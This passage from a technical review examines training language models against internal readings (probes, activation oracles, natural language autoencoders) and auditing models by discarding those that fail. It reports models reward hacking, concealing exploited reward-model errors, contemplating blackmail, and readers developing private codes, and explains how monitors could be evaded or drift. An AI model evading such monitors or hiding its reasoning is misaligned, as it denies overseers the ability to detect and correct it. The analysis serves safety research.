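Prasad and colleagues also keep the probes simple. They argue that a large reward model can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, some of which fail on new text, while a small probe that reuses the model's existing features has fewer ways to go wrong. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger reward models withstood optimisation better. The two results may not conflict, because a small probe on a 12-billion-parameter model also benefits from what that model has learned. These probes are still more complex than a basic probe, which is a one-line formula, because they combine information from every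 token of a repair.

The original Gemma also rates each repair for legibility and substance. Without these ratings, training might find nonsense that happens to score well with the probe, or favour safe but useless retractions such as "some of this may be wrong". Each rating is a yes-or-no answer that multiplies the probe's score, so a failed rating cancels the reward. An illegible repair also incurs a small penalty.

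This judge has the same weights as the model that the probes read, so a text that misleads one may well mislead the other. The judge also rates how specific a repair is, not whether it is true. In one published example, Gemma named two makers of surgical instruments, one apparently invented and one real, and its repair denied that either had been a prominent manufacturer at the time. That repair is legible and specific, so only the correction probe determines whether a repair like it earns a reward.

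Because of the 0.95 cap in the training code, a repair gains nothing by pushing the probe's estimate any higher, which removes some of the incentive to search for extreme texts. The researchers also replaced the KL penalty's reference model with the current one after 192 updates, so from then on the penalty no longer held the model close to its original version.

The safeguards also don't protect against Gemini's mistakes. The probes learned from Gemini's labels, and Gemini graded the final results with the same prompts, so a repair that exploited its errors would raise both the reward and the reported success rate. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand during the project, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. They think the model could plausibly learn to evade the probes with more optimisation. The share of fixed claims was still rising when training stopped,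 so the run may have ended before the true score reached its peak.

### Whether the probes still worked after training

Prasad and colleagues tested whether training had damaged the reward probes. They had the trained model write 32 repairs for each flagged claim and used the probes to choose one, running the probes once on the frozen copy's activations and once on the trained model's own. The chosen repairs succeeded about 55% of the time either way. The researchers conclude that the probes rank repairs equally well with either set of activations, so a developer can discard the original model after training.

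This test could in principle reveal drift, because probes that no longer suited the trained model's activations would choose worse repairs, but it was not very sensitive. A single repair from the trained model, with no selection, succeeded in 52% of cases. Selection added three points, so even a probe that chose at random might have lowered the result by only about that much. The share of outright fixes rose more, from 16% to 23%, but part of that rise may come from the procedure's first step, a majority vote among the 32 repairs on whether to correct or retract.

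The test could not detect text that misleads both versions of the model, because both read the same repairs. Before training, choosing the best of 32 raised the success rate from 17% to 31%. The much smaller gain after training may only mean that the trained model's repairs resemble one another more. It could also mean that the probes score the remaining bad repairs highly.

Researchers could separate these explanations by having the frozen copy read repairs from before and after training, then comparing the probes' AUC on the two sets. The labels should come from people or from a grader not used in training. A lower AUC on the later repairs would mean that the model had learned to write text that the probes misjudge.

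Even so, the probes cannot have been badly wrong about most repairs. Gemini, which could look up the facts, judged 52% of the trained model's repairs successful, up from 17% before training.

The probes that flag false claims also worked about as well after training as before. Applied to each model's own activations, they caught 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's, with about the same number of false alarms. This is good evidence that this amount of training caused little harmful drift, but it isn't evidence about evasion, because the reward provided no incentive to hide false claims from these probes.

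### Correcting what preference data teaches

An internal signal can also adjust the reward when a model learns from a fixed dataset. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied preference training on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. They used sparse autoencoder features to find which concepts distinguish chosen responses from rejected ones, and so to predict, before training, what the model will learn.

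In a test on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, with the model Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much groups of related features changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). Some examples in the dataset rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the model did refuse fewer harmful requests after training.

To stop a model from learning an unwanted concept $u$, they subtract a score for that concept from the reward:

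$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y)$$

Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" the concept. In DPO, where the model's own probabilities stand in for the reward, one can write the probability that the chosen response wins as

$$P = \sigma(\Delta r' + \lambda\, \Delta s_u)$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the chosen and the rejected response. The size of the update from a pair is proportional to $1 - P$. At the start of training $\Delta r' = 0$, so without the correction $P = 0.5$. Suppose the chosen response contains much more of the unwanted concept, so that $\lambda\,\Delta s_u = 2$. Then $P$ is already 0.88, and the pair changes the model about a quarter as much as it otherwise would. Both responses are fixed, so the model cannot look for new wording that lowers the concept score.

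In tests on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, Bhalla and colleagues found that this correction was the most consistent way to increase refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It was less precise when concepts overlapped. Most methods they used against a single formatting habit, such as bold text, also changed others, such as tables and emoji. Their best interventions reliably reduced only one of four narrower behaviours, adding invented links to answers on sensitive topics. The other three included flattery in answers about physics.

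Their most relevant result for monitoring comes from a different method, activation steering, which adds a concept's direction to the activations during training. When they added the refusal direction while the model learned from the chosen responses, adding that direction to the trained model produced refusals less reliably. A direction recomputed from the trained model was also weaker than normal, though by less. The refusal direction kept more of its effect when they changed the reward instead.

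Bhalla and colleagues suggest that forcing a change through one layer gives the model an incentive to counteract it, while changing the reward leaves the model free to adapt in different ways. They measured how well the direction controls refusals, and a probe might still be able to read a direction that controls behaviour less well. But the result fits Fel and colleagues' finding that differentiating through a probe damages it more than using its score as a reward.

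### Monitors for cheating, and Goodfire's interest in them

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) applies probes to cheating. Goodfire's researchers found a direction in activation space by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples. This direction also responds strongly to a passage from ordinary web text about computers built to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use, which suggests it encodes something broader than a quirk of code.

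The researchers found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three capable open models on three benchmarks for AI agents. They define reward hacking broadly enough to include reciting a remembered solution when the model was told to solve the problem. They report that their probes caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed.

Goodfire proposes using these probes to pause a training run while a model is cheating, and to find faulty or impossible tasks so developers can repair them before training continues. Neither use puts the probe's score into the reward. Repairing a task also removes the benefit of cheating on it, even in attempts the probe missed. The company says it is still investigating how such measures could keep models from learning to cheat.

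Goodfire has also trained models directly against a reward-hacking probe, using the number task described earlier, in which a model could open a forbidden file. Booth reports in the TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the effect carried over to chess problems, where a model trained on the number task without a penalty looked at the forbidden answers 99% of the time and a model trained with the penalty did so less than 1% of the time. The models were about a three-hundredth the size of the largest current systems.

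Goodfire rents its interpretability tools to other AI companies, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. It would benefit if developers came to regard training on internal signals as safe. That is no reason to dismiss its experiments, and Goodfire reports unfavourable results too. But all the favourable evidence in this section comes from Goodfire, and many of the same people worked on several of these studies.

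No independent team appears to have repeated the hallucination experiment. The nearest outside test, the biography task by Wong and colleagues, had a worse result. Their hallucination probe missed most of the padded biographies that the model wrote during training. However, they read the trained model's activations instead of a frozen copy's, and their task rewarded padding, so the two results do not contradict each other.

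### Why factual error may be the easier case

The most important difference may be what the two tasks reward. In the experiment by Prasad and colleagues, a false claim earns nothing, and a model that doesn't know the right answer can retract the claim and still receive a reward of up to about 0.6. In the macro task, a cheat that escapes the probe still earns the task reward. The argument for not training on an internal signal depends on undetected cheating being rewarded, which is true of much deception but hardly at all true of the Prasad experiment.

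Prasad and colleagues also suggest that the model has information about its errors that it doesn't use. It may not be sure that a user wants accuracy, since people also ask it for fiction, or earlier training may have rewarded confident answers. If so, training on the probes gives the model a reason to use that information. A model that lies deliberately already uses its knowledge that the statement is false, so it would instead need a reason to stop lying.

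Prasad and colleagues say they would like to address sycophancy next. It would be a harder test because, although people can often check whether an answer is correct, users may still reward the model for agreeing with them when they are wrong.

A frozen copy is also better at detecting false claims than hidden intentions. It has roughly the same knowledge as the trained model, so it can often recognise a false claim about a court case from the text alone. But if training has taught the model to leave a subtle fault in its code on purpose, the frozen copy may represent the fault as an honest mistake or not notice it at all. Only the trained model's activations would reflect the intention. Developers would have to read those activations to detect it, and if they used that reading as a reward, drift in the trained model could again change the score.

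## What changes when another AI writes the reading?

A probe measures one property that researchers chose in advance. Developers who worry about a model's motives may not know which property to choose, and an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder (NLA) might describe a property nobody thought to look for. But these readers are language models, and their training may not have required their output to be true. To turn that output into a reward, a developer also needs another AI to judge what it means. Each step adds errors that a model in training could learn to exploit.

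### How researchers train an activation oracle

An oracle learns from questions whose answers the researchers already know. Karvonen and colleagues used about a million examples. In some, the target model was told to behave a certain way, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle had to answer questions about the assistant's tone from the activations. Others were yes-or-no questions adapted from existing classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. The rest needed no labels, because the oracle received activations from a short run of tokens and had to predict the tokens just before or after it.

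The oracle is a copy of the target model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that are the only ones to change in training. At each placeholder token in the oracle's prompt, researchers add an activation $v$ from the target model to the oracle's own activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The scaling gives the added part the same length as $h$, so only the direction of $v$ carries information. Training takes little compute, about 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters.

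None of the training activations came from a model with a secret, so an audit that uses the oracle relies on it to generalise to models that do have one. On models based on Google's Gemma-2-9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. On another test, where a model followed encoded instructions that it would not reveal, the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool.

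An oracle's training data affects which behaviours it can detect. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares two oracles that differ only in their data. The first had an AUC of 0.81 for reward hacking and 0.83 for sycophancy. The second had 0.95 for reward hacking but 0.76 for sycophancy, and its average over five tests was lower. A developer who picks the second oracle to deter reward hacking would therefore be worse at detecting sycophancy.

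### How researchers train a natural language autoencoder

An NLA doesn't need questions with known answers, but it does need some initial training. Its verbalizer and reconstructor both begin as copies of the target model, and a copy given an activation in place of a word writes nonsense at first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both on the Claude-written summaries described earlier, which covered texts cut off at random points. They recorded the target model's activation $h$ at the last token of each text, then trained the verbalizer to write the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

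Reinforcement learning then replaces the summaries. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and the reconstructor turns each description $z$ into an estimate $AR(z)$. The two models together minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\big]$$

The verbalizer gets a higher reward when this error is lower, and the reconstructor learns at the same time to make better use of the descriptions. The target model's weights do not change.

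Researchers track progress by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|h - \bar h\|^2\big]}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.3 to 0.4 with the summaries alone and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning.

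Nothing in this loss requires the words to be true. Suppose the verbalizer swaps "cat" and "dog" in every description, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it does anything else. If $\pi$ is the swap, then

$$\|h - AR(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z)))\|^2 = \|h - AR(z)\|^2$$

Any reversible change of wording leaves the loss and the FVE exactly the same, even one that turns every description of a cat into a description of a dog.

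In practice, the starting summaries and a KL penalty keep the descriptions in ordinary English. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left out the summaries in early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose. But the KL penalty only keeps the verbalizer close to its starting point, even if the descriptions it started with were false.

### An NLA that started from false descriptions

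In August 2026, researchers tested how much the starting descriptions matter. They used Anthropic's published code to train NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only what they asked Claude to write at the start.

The researchers first added the same sentence to every description, saying that Carthage must be destroyed. Reinforcement learning removed it within the first 100 of 780 updates. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves. After 200 updates, fewer than 1% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage. The researchers attribute this to the length limit on descriptions, since words that don't vary with the activation waste space.

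In the most important test, the researchers told Claude to make every statement false. They later had Claude Opus 4.8 split the NLAs' descriptions of 1,000 new texts into separate claims and judge whether each was true of the text. They called the true claims "plausible" because a claim can be true of the text without describing what the model was computing.

| | FVE at the start | FVE at the end | Plausible claims at the start | Plausible claims at the end |
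|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal descriptions | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False descriptions | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false descriptions explained 68% of the variance, nearly as much as the normal NLA, although more than 99% of its claims were implausible. A developer who checked only the variance explained could hardly have told the two apart. Reinforcement learning made the first NLA's claims only slightly more truthful, and it made the normal NLA's claims less truthful.

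A few true words may have been enough for a good reconstruction. Even when Claude was trying to write falsehoods, it almost always quoted the last word of the text correctly. The last paragraph of a description covers that word and matters most for the reconstruction. An NLA whose starting descriptions contained only that paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have carried information, because Claude's inventions tended to stay close to the subject of the text. If Claude regularly described a cake recipe as a bread recipe, the reconstructor could learn that "bread" meant cake.

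Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early example from Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

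In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto tested specific claims in the descriptions from another Qwen NLA by changing one at a time to a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstruction got worse for only about 2% of the claims. The test is not very sensitive, so the true share is probably higher, but most of the FVE evidently came from the general subject of the text.

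Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial texts whose content was known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbalizer made false statements that the reconstructor relied on. A separately trained reconstructor could make little use of these statements.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence of hidden codes in their NLAs. Shuffling the points in a description, paraphrasing it or translating it into French lowered the FVE only slightly. But these changes preserve meaning, so they would preserve a code in which "dog" means cat. The tests are therefore better at ruling out codes that depend on exact wording than at ruling out codes made of false statements.

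### How accurate the readings are before any training pressure

The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 makes more true claims than the small Qwen NLAs, even though its FVE was lower, at 0.61, in the same kind of test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the NLA's claims against the text. Haiku found support for about 64% of claims about the theme, 28% of claims that named a person, place or work, and 24% of claims about details such as quotations. For example, for a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that the text did not mention.

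Claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average, so this is a weak test of any single claim. These results concern claims about the text's content, and claims about the model's motives may be more or less reliable.

Another weakness of oracles is that their answers depend on how the question is worded. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned NLA verbalizers into oracles, simply rewording the question changed the scores by up to 10%. Asking whether the assistant gave an answer out of ethical concern, rather than why it gave that answer, suggests an explanation. An oracle can then produce a convincing story around that suggestion, whereas an NLA receives no such cue.

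Oracles can also rank responses well and still give useless answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) asked an oracle whether a model's reasoning was sycophantic. Its answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance, because it usually answered "No". But the probability it assigned to "Yes" was generally higher for sycophantic reasoning, with an AUC of 0.83. Penalizing the model for each "Yes" would have had almost no effect here, but penalizing it based on the probability of "Yes" could have worked.

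An oracle's stated confidence doesn't help developers tell whether its answer is right. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles that named a secret word correctly in 17% to 65% of cases. One gave 100% confidence for both a right and a wrong answer about the same word. When the researchers asked the question twenty times, the right answer came up 75% of the time and the wrong one 10%. The oracles did better still when they scored a list of 20 possible words instead of writing an answer, but developers may not have such a list for a vague question about motives.

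Keeping only the answers on which repeated samples agree makes an oracle more accurate, but leaves it with fewer answers. Bauer and colleagues raised accuracy on a secret-word task from 47% to 94% by requiring at least 80% agreement among ten samples, but only 19% of cases met that threshold. A developer who penalised only these high-agreement readings would punish fewer honest responses, but would probably also miss most deceptive ones.

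A correct reading may contain nothing beyond what is in the text. An oracle can infer the surrounding text from the activations and then guess the answer as any reader of that text would. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that when an oracle correctly explained why a model had changed its mind, it was mostly repeating nearby keywords. On topics censored in Chinese models, the oracle's answers mostly reflected its own background knowledge. Training against such an oracle may have much the same result as training against a monitor that reads the text.

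Some descriptions clearly go beyond the text, such as the one that called the empty variable in the macro task a trick. Descriptions are therefore useful as suggestions for people to investigate. That isn't enough to justify using them as a reward, because training acts on every score before anyone can investigate it.

### How errors could pass into the reward

No published experiment appears to use an oracle's answers or an NLA's descriptions as a reward for the model they describe. What would happen therefore has to be inferred, mostly from probe experiments such as those in *The Obfuscation Atlas*.

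*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sets up most of the pipeline this training would need, but doesn't use the output as a reward. A Qwen model is asked to look up a fact with a broken tool, and the researchers keep the cases in which it invents the fact and doesn't admit it. The NLA describes an activation from the invented passage, and a language model judges whether the description suggests that Qwen knows it is being untruthful. The results varied so much with the random seed that the researchers didn't use this test to compare NLAs. That variation would also make the results a poor basis for a reward.

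If developers added a penalty to this chain, the reward could be

$$r(y) = R(y) - \lambda \max_{t \in T} j(z_t)$$

where $T$ is a random sample of tokens from response $y$, $z_t$ is the description of the activation at token $t$, and $j$ is 1 if the judge finds deception in it and 0 if not. As with a probe in the reward, only the text term of the gradient remains, so training would mainly change what the model writes.

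An oracle's answer could also be part of the loss itself. The probability that it answers "Yes" to a fixed question is a smooth function of the activation, so the training algorithm can calculate how to lower it. Fel and colleagues found that differentiating through a probe quickly made it less accurate, and an oracle might be just as vulnerable.

The target model's activations may drift away from the ones the reader was trained on. About 95% of the training text for Anthropic's NLAs resembled ordinary pretraining text, and the rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models. A model learning to complete long programming tasks may produce quite different activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs transfer well between versions of a model, but they did not study this carefully. If the descriptions become vaguer on some kinds of text, those kinds will lead to fewer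 penalties, and training will favour them.

The false claims a verbalizer makes usually stay close to the theme of the text, so an honest answer about fraud could produce a description that mentions deception. Training against such descriptions would teach the model to avoid the subject. The model could also learn to write excuses when it cheats, because a verbalizer that partly reconstructs the text may repeat them.

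The judge adds its own biases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it hard to build a judge that could tell a description of a model noticing a test from one that only described the format of a task. Their final version agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. But that figure doesn't show whether the judge would stay accurate during training. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, training made the language-model judges much less accurate.

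A judge that only reads descriptions should be harder to mislead, since the target model can't write to it directly. But NLA descriptions sometimes quote the text word for word, so a persuasive sentence in the response could still reach the judge.

The choice of tokens also matters. Suppose a response has 2,000 tokens, and the descriptions of 40 of them show signs of deception. A random sample of 50 tokens will include at least one of the 40 about 64% of the time ($1 - 0.98^{50}$). If the response grows to 8,000 tokens with the same number of revealing tokens, this falls to 22%. The penalty would then favor long answers, even if the deception and the reader stayed the same. In an Anthropic test where a model could resort to blackmail, the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. The NLA measure missed this more often than a monitor of the text did, apparently because few of the sampled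 tokens came from the relevant passage.

An AI reader that starts as a copy of the target model may share its blind spots. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger sets off, may be unable to put the trigger into words. A reader copied from that model may be unable to do so either. If the judge comes from the same family of models, it may not recognise the problem even when the reader's description hints at it.

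Starting the verbalizer as a copy of the target model can also help. In one audit, the target model had learned to exploit errors in the reward models used to train it, and to conceal this. The verbalizer started as a copy of this model and learned only from ordinary text, yet its descriptions revealed that the model knew about the errors. An NLA that read a later layer mentioned some of the resulting habits but not the model's knowledge of the errors, so the choice of layer can also cause an NLA to miss information.

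### When most penalties fall on honest responses

Even if the model doesn't evade the reader, training with a reader that seems accurate can punish more honest responses than deceptive ones. In an invented example, 5% of responses are deceptive, and the reader and judge together catch 60% of these but wrongly flag 4% of honest responses. Out of 1,000 responses, training would punish 30 deceptive ones and 38 honest ones.

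| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 50 | 950 |
| Penalised | 30 | 38 |

Only 30 of the 68 penalties (44%) go to deceptive responses. If training reduces deception to 1% of responses and the error rates stay the same, this share falls to 13%.

The false-alarm rate in this invented example matches the one Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found when they measured whether Claude registered that it was being tested. Their method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming transcripts, or 4%. With so few transcripts, the true rate could easily be 1% or 10%. At a rate of 1%, deception would account for 76% of the penalties in the example, and at 10% it would account for 24%.

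Some current oracles would do worse than the example. One oracle tested on reward hacking had an AUC of 0.81. If its scores for deceptive and honest responses follow two bell curves of equal width, catching 60% of deceptive responses would also mean flagging about 16% of honest ones, and only one penalty in six would fall on deception. With an AUC of 0.95, about 62% of penalties would fall on deception.

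Training may still work even if the share is low. In the example, a deceptive response receives a penalty 60% of the time and an honest one only 4% of the time, so on average the penalty still favours honesty. If the false alarms were random, they would mostly slow learning.

But both false alarms in Anthropic's test were on conversations about designing evaluations, so they were not random. Suppose all 38 false alarms in the example fall on 95 honest responses about fraud or testing, so that 40% of those responses are penalised. If deception earns an extra 0.5 in task reward, the penalty has to be about 0.9 to cancel this gain ($0.5 / (0.60 - 0.04)$). An honest answer on these subjects then loses 0.36 on average. If a refusal or a change of subject loses less reward than that, training will favour it.

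Developers could reduce false alarms by requiring two suspicious descriptions instead of one. If 1% of the descriptions of an honest response wrongly suggested deception, and these errors were independent, a rule that required only one suspicious description out of 50 would flag 39% of honest responses. Requiring two would lower this to 9%, but it would also lower the detection rate from 64% to 26% in the earlier example with 40 revealing tokens out of 2,000. Neighbouring descriptions tend to repeat one another's errors, though, so requiring two would probably help less than this calculation suggests.

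### Whether retraining the reader helps

If a reader becomes less accurate because the target model has changed, developers could train the reader further on the new activations. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The researchers gave an NLA the difference between the activations of a model with a secret word and those of the original model. For most models, the NLA's description contained the secret word. Training the NLA further on such differences helped it recover the secret words of models it had not seen during training.

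Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that retraining can also have the opposite effect. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to each hint at one of five secret words, then trained a separate oracle on the activations of each version. In the clearest case, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model was worse at reading that model than any of the other oracles.

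| Oracle trained on | Names the secret word | Names it or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| The model it has to read | 35% | 51% |

A probe could still find the word in the activations of the oracle that failed to name it, so the information had not disappeared. When the researchers removed the effects of the oracle's training from its middle layers, the oracle again assigned a higher probability to the word. They also tested the "leaf" and "moon" oracles on a model that had both words as secrets. Each oracle gave its own word a low probability and the other word a much higher one.

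A likely explanation is that the oracle may have learned to ignore traces of the secret word, because they were present throughout its training but never needed to answer the questions. It did not inherit the secret-keeping behavior, because all the oracles started from the original Qwen model. The effect was smaller for models that had learned to refuse questions about the word, and these models were harder for every oracle to read. The study covered only one base model and five words.

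If this explanation is right, a model that cheats in nearly every response could be a poor source of training data for its own oracle. Signs of cheating would almost always be present, and the oracle might learn to ignore them unless some of its training questions were about cheating. Developers could include activations from honest models or earlier checkpoints, as Blasi Núñez and colleagues did in effect by using differences. They could also keep the original oracle and compare its answers with the retrained oracle's. Neither precaution has been tested on a model that learns to cheat during reinforcement learning.

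Retraining an NLA poses a different problem because its loss does not require true descriptions. The verbalizer and reconstructor could adapt to the new activations and the FVE could recover while the descriptions remained inaccurate. Dingeto tried rewarding a verbalizer for making specific claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose, but a separate check of individual claims showed no improvement. The verbalizer had mainly learned to arrange its sentences differently.

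Changing the target model to suit the reader can be worse. In another experiment by Dingeto, training pulled a model's activations towards their own reconstructions. The model predicted text no worse than before, but new probes could no longer find information that its activations had previously contained. Reconstructions leave out much of what an activation contains, so making the activations more like them removed some of that information. In *Can You Hide From a Natural Language Autoencoder?*, fine-tuning made a model harder for an NLA to read, partly because the behaviour itself weakened, but the training signal did not include the NLA's output.

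Dingeto had more success training the target model to keep chosen facts readable. During training, small extra classifiers predicted these facts from the activations, and the model learned to make their predictions accurate. The correct answers came from the text, not from another reading. In the artificial texts, a new NLA then described the chosen facts correctly almost every time. In Pythia-160M, a very small language model, the share of true statements rose from 6% to about 45%, while a new probe could recover the facts much more reliably.

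This method rewards a model for being readable rather than for appearing innocent, so it doesn't give the model an incentive to evade the reader. But developers need to know the correct answers during training, and they don't know a model's hidden motives. The effect also didn't last. When Dingeto removed the classifiers and continued training, it faded within a few hundred updates. And a model may store a fact where a probe can read it without using that copy of the fact. When Dingeto altered the relevant activations, the model's behaviour barely changed.

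## Is choosing between models safer than training against the signal?

A reader can lose accuracy when training changes the model it reads, and retraining the reader creates other problems. Developers could instead train a model without using the reader, audit the finished model with it, and then keep or discard the model. This still favours models that the reader wrongly clears, but much more weakly than training the model with a penalty based on the reader's output, provided the developers discard the models that fail. If they repair a failed model and audit it again, much of this advantage can disappear.

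### Discarding a model instead of penalising it

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues for this approach with an invented example. A model is aligned if it has the aims its developers intended, and misaligned otherwise. The developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of them work. They also have a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The test is easy to circumvent, because every misaligned model that fails it has nearly the same weights as some misaligned model that passes.

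If the developers train a model with a loss that penalizes failing the test, and the model passes, then by the post's estimate it has about a 10% chance of being aligned. This is the same as without the test, because a tiny change to a misaligned model is enough to remove the penalty. Suppose they instead save the test for the end of training, discard any model that fails, and start again with another idea from the list. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

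The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is, as the post acknowledges, a guess about how gradient updates would change the model. That guess can be wrong, since large enough probe and KL penalties produced honest models in *The Obfuscation Atlas*.

The post also offers an analogy. Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, so the first person who succeeds probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first person to walk past gets the translation from ChatGPT. Alice and Bob use the same test, but only people who read Bob's poster can prepare for it.

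Discarding models that fail helps little if aligned models are very rare or the test is poor. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the rest, a pass raises the probability of alignment to only 2%. In the earlier example, passing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise the probability of alignment from 50% to 90%, although the developers would have to train about 11 models on average to find one that passes both. But tests may not be independent. In Wong and colleagues' experiments, training against one language-model judge also made three others less accurate.

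### What a passed audit is worth

Consider a more favourable case, also invented, in which 20% of candidate models are misaligned. The audit passes 95% of aligned candidates and 10% of misaligned ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model that passes is misaligned is

$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.20 \times 0.10}{0.20 \times 0.10 + 0.80 \times 0.95} \approx 2.6\%$$

If the share of misaligned models that pass rises from 10% to 50%, this probability rises to 11.6%. If it reaches 95%, the audit no longer distinguishes the two groups and the probability returns to 20%.

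The pass rate can rise like this even if nobody trains on the audit. Developers who have spent months on a model may be reluctant to discard it, so they adjust the training recipe, train the model a little further and repeat the audit. Suppose none of these repairs affects the misalignment, but each changes the model enough to give it a new, independent 10% chance of passing. A misaligned model then has a $1 - 0.9^7$, or about 52%, chance of passing at least one of seven audits. Nearly every aligned model also passes at some point, so a model that eventually passes has about an 11.5% chance of being misaligned.

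If the developers had discarded each failed model and trained a fresh one, the probability would have stayed at 2.6%, because each new candidate would have had the same 80% chance of being aligned.

That calculation assumes that one failure reveals nothing about the next candidate. A commenter on the post doubted this, since alignment may turn out to be easy, in which case many ideas work, or hard, in which case almost none do. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, likewise argues that each failure should lower the developers' estimate of how many of their models are aligned.

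For example, suppose there is an 80% chance that the developers' training method is sound, in which case 5% of its models are misaligned, and a 20% chance that it is flawed, in which case 80% are. As before, 20% of candidates are misaligned on average, and the audit is just as accurate.

| Failed candidates before the first pass | Probability that the model that passes is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% |
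| 1 | 11% |
| 2 | 24% |

After two failures, the developers should worry more about a model that passes than they did about an average candidate before any audit. The failures are strong evidence that the method is flawed, and one pass does not outweigh them. The reply therefore recommends using a good test mainly to decide which training ideas to abandon, instead of retrying until a model passes.

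The reply also disputes that developers should always keep a test out of training. It puts the argument in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{misaligned})}{P(\text{aligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}$$

Training on a test usually makes the last fraction worse, but it may improve the one before it by producing a larger share of aligned models. In the example, if training makes misaligned models five times as likely to pass, the developers are no worse off as long as it also cuts the odds of misalignment by a factor of five. That would mean reducing the share of misaligned candidates from 20% to just under 5%.

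This might happen, for example, if developers apply the test early. A weak model may be unable to evade a test that a more capable one could evade easily, and its values may still be easy to change. Training on the test at that stage could push the model towards good values, even if the test is useless by the end. Discarding models is also expensive. In the post's original example, developers would discard four or five models on average before one passed. The reply describes hypothetical runs that cost $10 billion each, and an organisation that can afford only one would care mostly about whether its first model is aligned.

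This is a real gap in the original argument, but it is hard for developers to take advantage of it, because they can observe how many models pass the audit but not how many are misaligned. In the example, 78% of candidates pass at first. Suppose the developers change their training and the figure rises to 86%. That could mean that only 11% of their models are now misaligned and the audit works as well as before, in which case a model that passes has a 1.2% probability of being misaligned. It could also mean that 20% are still misaligned and half of those now pass, in which case the probability is 11.6%, nearly ten times higher.

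### How much pressure a choice applies

Suppose developers train $n$ candidates and keep the one with the best reading. To measure how far this choice moves the result, give each candidate a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, where 0.9 means that its reading is better than 90% of those the training method would produce. For a random candidate, every value of $u$ is equally likely. For the best of $n$, the probability density is $nu^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence between the two is

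$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ this is 1.8 nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

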